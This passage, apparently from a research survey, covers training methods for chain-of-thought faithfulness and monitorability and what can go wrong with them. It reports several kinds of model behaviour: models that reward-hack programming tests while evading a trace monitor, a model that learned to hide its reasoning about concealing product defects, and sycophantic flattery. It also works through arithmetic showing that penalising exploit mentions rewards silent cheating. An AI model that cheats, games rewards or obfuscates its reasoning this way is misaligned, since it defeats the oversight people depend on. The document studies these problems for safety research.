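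During FaithRL training, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while it did not meaningfully improve under ordinary GRPO. Because FaithRL rewards such support, a test on new tasks is more convincing. On GSM8K, where a model compared each step with a reference solution, 68.3% of steps in correctly answered problems passed after FaithRL, compared with 52.3% after GRPO.

The better answers seem to owe more to the new answer reward than to the step check. These are Qwen2.5-7B's averages over three benchmarks:

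| Training | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| GRPO | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| GRPO with the step check | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| GRPO with the new answer reward | 79.8% | 8.8% |
| Both (FaithRL) | 82.4% | 7.3% |

The step check alone reduced accuracy by five points, and the two changes together brought it almost back to GRPO's level. FaithRL took 13.7% more processor time than GRPO. The data is a greater burden, because someone has to mark which evidence each question requires. A model could also learn to write well-supported steps and still take its answer from elsewhere, since the method does not test whether the answer depends on the steps.

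### Training a model to admit what influenced it

The most direct attempt to improve honesty comes from Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They reward a trace if it helps another model, the simulator, to predict how the first model would have answered a changed question. With hints, the procedure is:

1. The model answers a question that contains a hint, and then the same question without it.
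2. The simulator reads the trace and answer from the hinted version, and predicts the answer to the plain version.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its trace to state the hint's influence. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a trace from which the simulator predicts correctly.
4. Training makes the successful traces more probable and the misleading ones less so.

Traces that always attributed the answer to the hint would fail whenever the hint had made no difference. The reward therefore favours traces that accurately report whether the hint influenced the answer. It does not depend on whether the model should have followed the hint.

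With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the share of hint-driven answers that a monitor caught rose from 12% to 87% on SNLI, a set of problems about whether one sentence follows from another. False alarms were below 3%. A monitor that saw only the answers did no better than before, so the improvement came from the traces. Task accuracy usually changed by no more than one or two points, and Hase and Potts think that also rewarding correct answers could prevent any loss.

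In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last donut and adds that they think it wasn't. The trained model reasons that it was wrong, then writes, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answers that it wasn't. The model still flatters the user, but a reader can now see this in the trace.

Rewriting reached a given score in about two hours, compared with more than ten for reinforcement learning with the same reward. It also generalized better to kinds of hints that were not in the training data. Reinforcement learning lengthened the average trace from 137 words to 187, while rewriting barely changed the length.

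However, the models became more open about only some kinds of influence. Training made little difference for hints *against* an option, such as a fake code comment marking it as incorrect. With Qwen3-235B, the monitor's score (the square root of recall times specificity) rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. When the changed question was a related question instead of the same one without a hint, the simulator's accuracy improved by only about two points. Training on hints did not carry over to these related questions either. The models seem to have learned to report particular kinds of influence rather than to explain their answers in general. Hase and Potts did not test whether the answer depends on the admission.

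*Learning to Be Monitored* tests three other ways to train for disclosure. The first privately instructs a copy of the model to describe how it uses each influence, then fine-tunes the original on the copy's traces without showing it those instructions. The second rewards the model according to separate judgements of its trace and its answer. The third uses the instructed copy to guide the model on the model's own samples. All three generally made influences easier to detect.

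The paper also shows that the usual score can exaggerate such gains. Some answers match a hint by chance, and nobody can say which of the monitor's detections belong to the answers that the hint caused. If a share $R$ of the matching answers is known to be due to the hint, and the monitor flags a share $f$ of all matching answers, its true detection rate lies between

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{f+R-1}{R}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \min\left(1,\ \frac{f}{R}\right).$$

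In the earlier example, $R$ was 80% and $f$ was 40%, so the true rate is anywhere from 25% to 50%. The g-mean² score uses the upper figure. Using the lower figure instead can reverse a result. For hints in logic problems, one method raised Qwen3.5-4B's score by 12.45 points when the score was calculated with the upper figure, but lowered it by 6.22 points with the lower one.

### Rewarding traces that carry information about the output

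A developer can't write hints for every influence that might matter. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, therefore reward a trace for being informative about whatever the model does next, without naming any behaviour to look for. They measure this by mutual information, which here is how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output once the prompt is known.

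For each prompt, the model writes $n$ traces $c_k$, each followed by an output $o_k$. A program then computes how probable each output would have been after every one of the traces. Leaving out a correction for length, the reward for trace $i$ is

$$m_i = \log p_\theta(o_i \mid x, c_i) - \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_\theta(o_i \mid x, c_k)\right).$$

If an output has a probability of 80% after its own trace and 20% after each of three other traces, the average is 35% and the reward is $\log(0.80/0.35) \approx 0.83$. If the output has a probability of 80% after all four traces, the reward is 0, because the trace made no difference.

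As that second case shows, if a model always gives the same output to a prompt, no trace can be informative in this sense, however honest it is. A trace in private code can carry plenty of information, yet people can't read it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues had shown in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that some mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient.

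The 2026 method discourages private codes by penalising changes in how the model gets from a given trace to an output. If a sentence used to lead to an honest program, the model incurs a penalty for giving it a new secret meaning. The method also caps the reward for traces that are already informative, so that training concentrates on the least informative ones.

Anwar and colleagues first tried to repair three models whose traces other training had damaged.

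In one case, a length penalty had compressed GPT-OSS-120B's traces. On difficult science questions, the repair recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the token savings. On AIME it recovered only 24%. The original loss was small, about 0.3 points on a four-point scale.

Another model had learned to pass visible programming tests by cheating while evading a monitor of its traces:

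| | Before repair | Information reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Programs that really work | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| False alarms | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

The third model was trained on invented documents, first about concealing product defects and then about a monitor that looked for signs of it. The model had learned to hide its reasoning even though no reward had depended on its traces. After the repair, it denied defects in 24.5% of the relevant conversations, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%.

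In their abstract, Anwar and colleagues claim to recover "most or all" of the lost monitorability, which seems generous, since the monitor still missed over 60% of the cheating programs after the full method was applied. Much of the benefit also came from a welcome change in the model's behaviour, rather than from traces that better revealed what it was already doing. When the researchers swapped traces between the old and repaired programming models, they found that the old model would also have turned most of the repaired model's traces into honest code.

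The method also helped undamaged models. After a 7-billion-weight model went through the training, two monitors and a probe of its internal activity all became better at predicting whether it would give an unsafe response. The weaker monitor's balanced accuracy on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, rose from 60.5% to 70.2%.

The evidence about whether answers depend on the trace is weaker. On science questions, the share of traces with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, well within the margin of error, while the average trace grew from 71 sentences to 115. The method doesn't check whether the reasoning is sound, so a trace can count toward that share because it contains the mistake that led to a wrong answer.

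### Consistency in vision-language models

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, studied models that answer questions about pictures. They checked only whether the conclusion of a trace matched the final answer. They call this faithfulness too, but explain that it is weaker than Jacovi and Goldberg's notion.

As reinforcement learning raised accuracy, traces and answers increasingly disagreed. An outcome filter permits this, as it did with the STaR trace whose reasoning supported "airport" but whose final answer was "train station". The disagreement was clearest when Zhao and colleagues began a model's trace with a false statement about the picture. Many models still answered correctly, but their traces supported a different answer. The models that best resisted such misleading text were also the most inconsistent, so they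 resisted it partly by giving answers that didn't depend on their own traces.

Training on pictures with added captions, some of them false, made the models harder to mislead but did not stop their traces from contradicting their answers. A reward for consistency brought traces and answers back into agreement. But when Zhao and colleagues combined it with the captions, training risked collapsing into shortcuts, and the models did not reliably become more robust. One likely reason is that consistency is easy to achieve. A trace that says only "the answer is B" agrees perfectly with the answer B, and so does a trace that copies a false caption supporting B.

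### How a reward on the trace can teach concealment

A model can raise any score on its trace by behaving better or by describing the same behaviour differently. Using such scores is most tempting when traces are most revealing. For example, while OpenAI was training a coding agent, the agent found two exploits that worked in nearly all of its training environments. A monitor that could see the agent's traces and actions was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests, so penalising the flagged traces might seem the obvious next step.

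Suppose that passing the tests earns a reward of 1, that an honest attempt passes 40% of the time, and that an exploit always passes. A developer subtracts 1 whenever the trace mentions the exploit. On average, the model then earns 0 for cheating openly, 0.4 for trying honestly and 1 for cheating silently, so the best policy is still to cheat, but without leaving evidence in the trace. Anwar and colleagues summarise earlier experiments as showing that penalising bad thoughts has taught models to conceal them while continuing to misbehave.

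Not every trace reward creates this incentive. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) distinguish three cases in their paper's title: aligned, orthogonal and in conflict. Jia and colleagues cite the paper among studies of when optimising a trace helps or harms monitoring. The test, applied before training, is whether the text that the trace reward favours also helps the model earn the task reward.

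| Relation to the task reward | Example | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Rewarding supported steps when the answer requires that evidence | The same text earns both rewards |
| Independent | Rewarding English when the language hardly affects accuracy | The wording changes, but there is little reason to hide anything |
| Conflicts | Penalising any mention of an exploit that earns the task reward | The model does best by keeping the exploit and dropping the mention |

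The length penalty in the coin-flip task is another example of a conflict.

The classification depends on the model as well as the rewards. A reward for written steps agrees with the task reward as long as the model needs those steps. If a later model can do the task without writing them, the two rewards become independent, and the steps can score well without helping the model reach the answer. A reward for admitting hints could also conflict with the task reward if following a bad hint earns task reward and admitting the hint sometimes leads the model to reject it. Hase and Potts did not combine their training with RLVR, so their results do not show what the combination would do.

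### Rewards on outputs that reach the trace

According to Anwar and colleagues, Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that supervising only a model's outputs can produce obfuscated traces even though the traces are left out of the reward, and that the obfuscation can carry over to tasks outside the training.

Training that judges only outputs can plausibly change the traces in two ways. First, the same weights write both, so a model that learns not to mention something in its output may stop mentioning it in the trace too. Second, filtering outputs also selects among traces. Suppose half of the traces mention an exploit, and the output also mentions it after 60% of those traces but only 10% of the rest. If a filter keeps only the samples whose outputs don't mention the exploit, the share of traces that mention it falls from 50% to 31% in one round.

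A strict outcome filter, which compares a number with an answer key, avoids most of this risk because a number can't contain a confession. The risk is greater when a model or a person grades a long written response for tone, safety or helpfulness, as developers do in much of their training. This kind of grading can change a model's traces even when the company truthfully says it never rewarded them.

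### Traces graded by accident

Some companies have also exposed traces to graders by accident. In the best-documented case, Anthropic reported in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's traces, mostly near the end of its training.

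Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after finding the earlier error. The subject came up again in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses it under the heading "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot".

OpenAI has also investigated its own accidental grading of reasoning traces. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* cites OpenAI's figure that the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (complete attempts at a task) for GPT-5.4 Thinking. This is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 8%, and neither percentage measures the effect on the model. The harm also depends on how the grader treats the trace. A grader that marked down every suspicious remark could do a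 lot of harm even if it scored only a small share of trajectories, while one that ignored the trace would do none.

According to the review, such an effect could go unnoticed even if monitorability scores stayed constant. Suppose a model mentions misaligned goals in one trace out of 1,000, and the affected grader marks those traces down. The model could learn to leave out these remarks and otherwise write exactly as before. A test with 10,000 ordinary traces would contain only about ten such remarks, so losing all of them would barely change the average score, even though they are the remarks a safety monitor most needs.

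OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. The reviewer accepts that the staff, or models searching for anomalies, may have read enough traces to rule it out, but finds that the public evidence does not. A stronger test would look for rare remarks directly, using prompts chosen to provoke them and comparing large numbers of traces from before and after the affected training.
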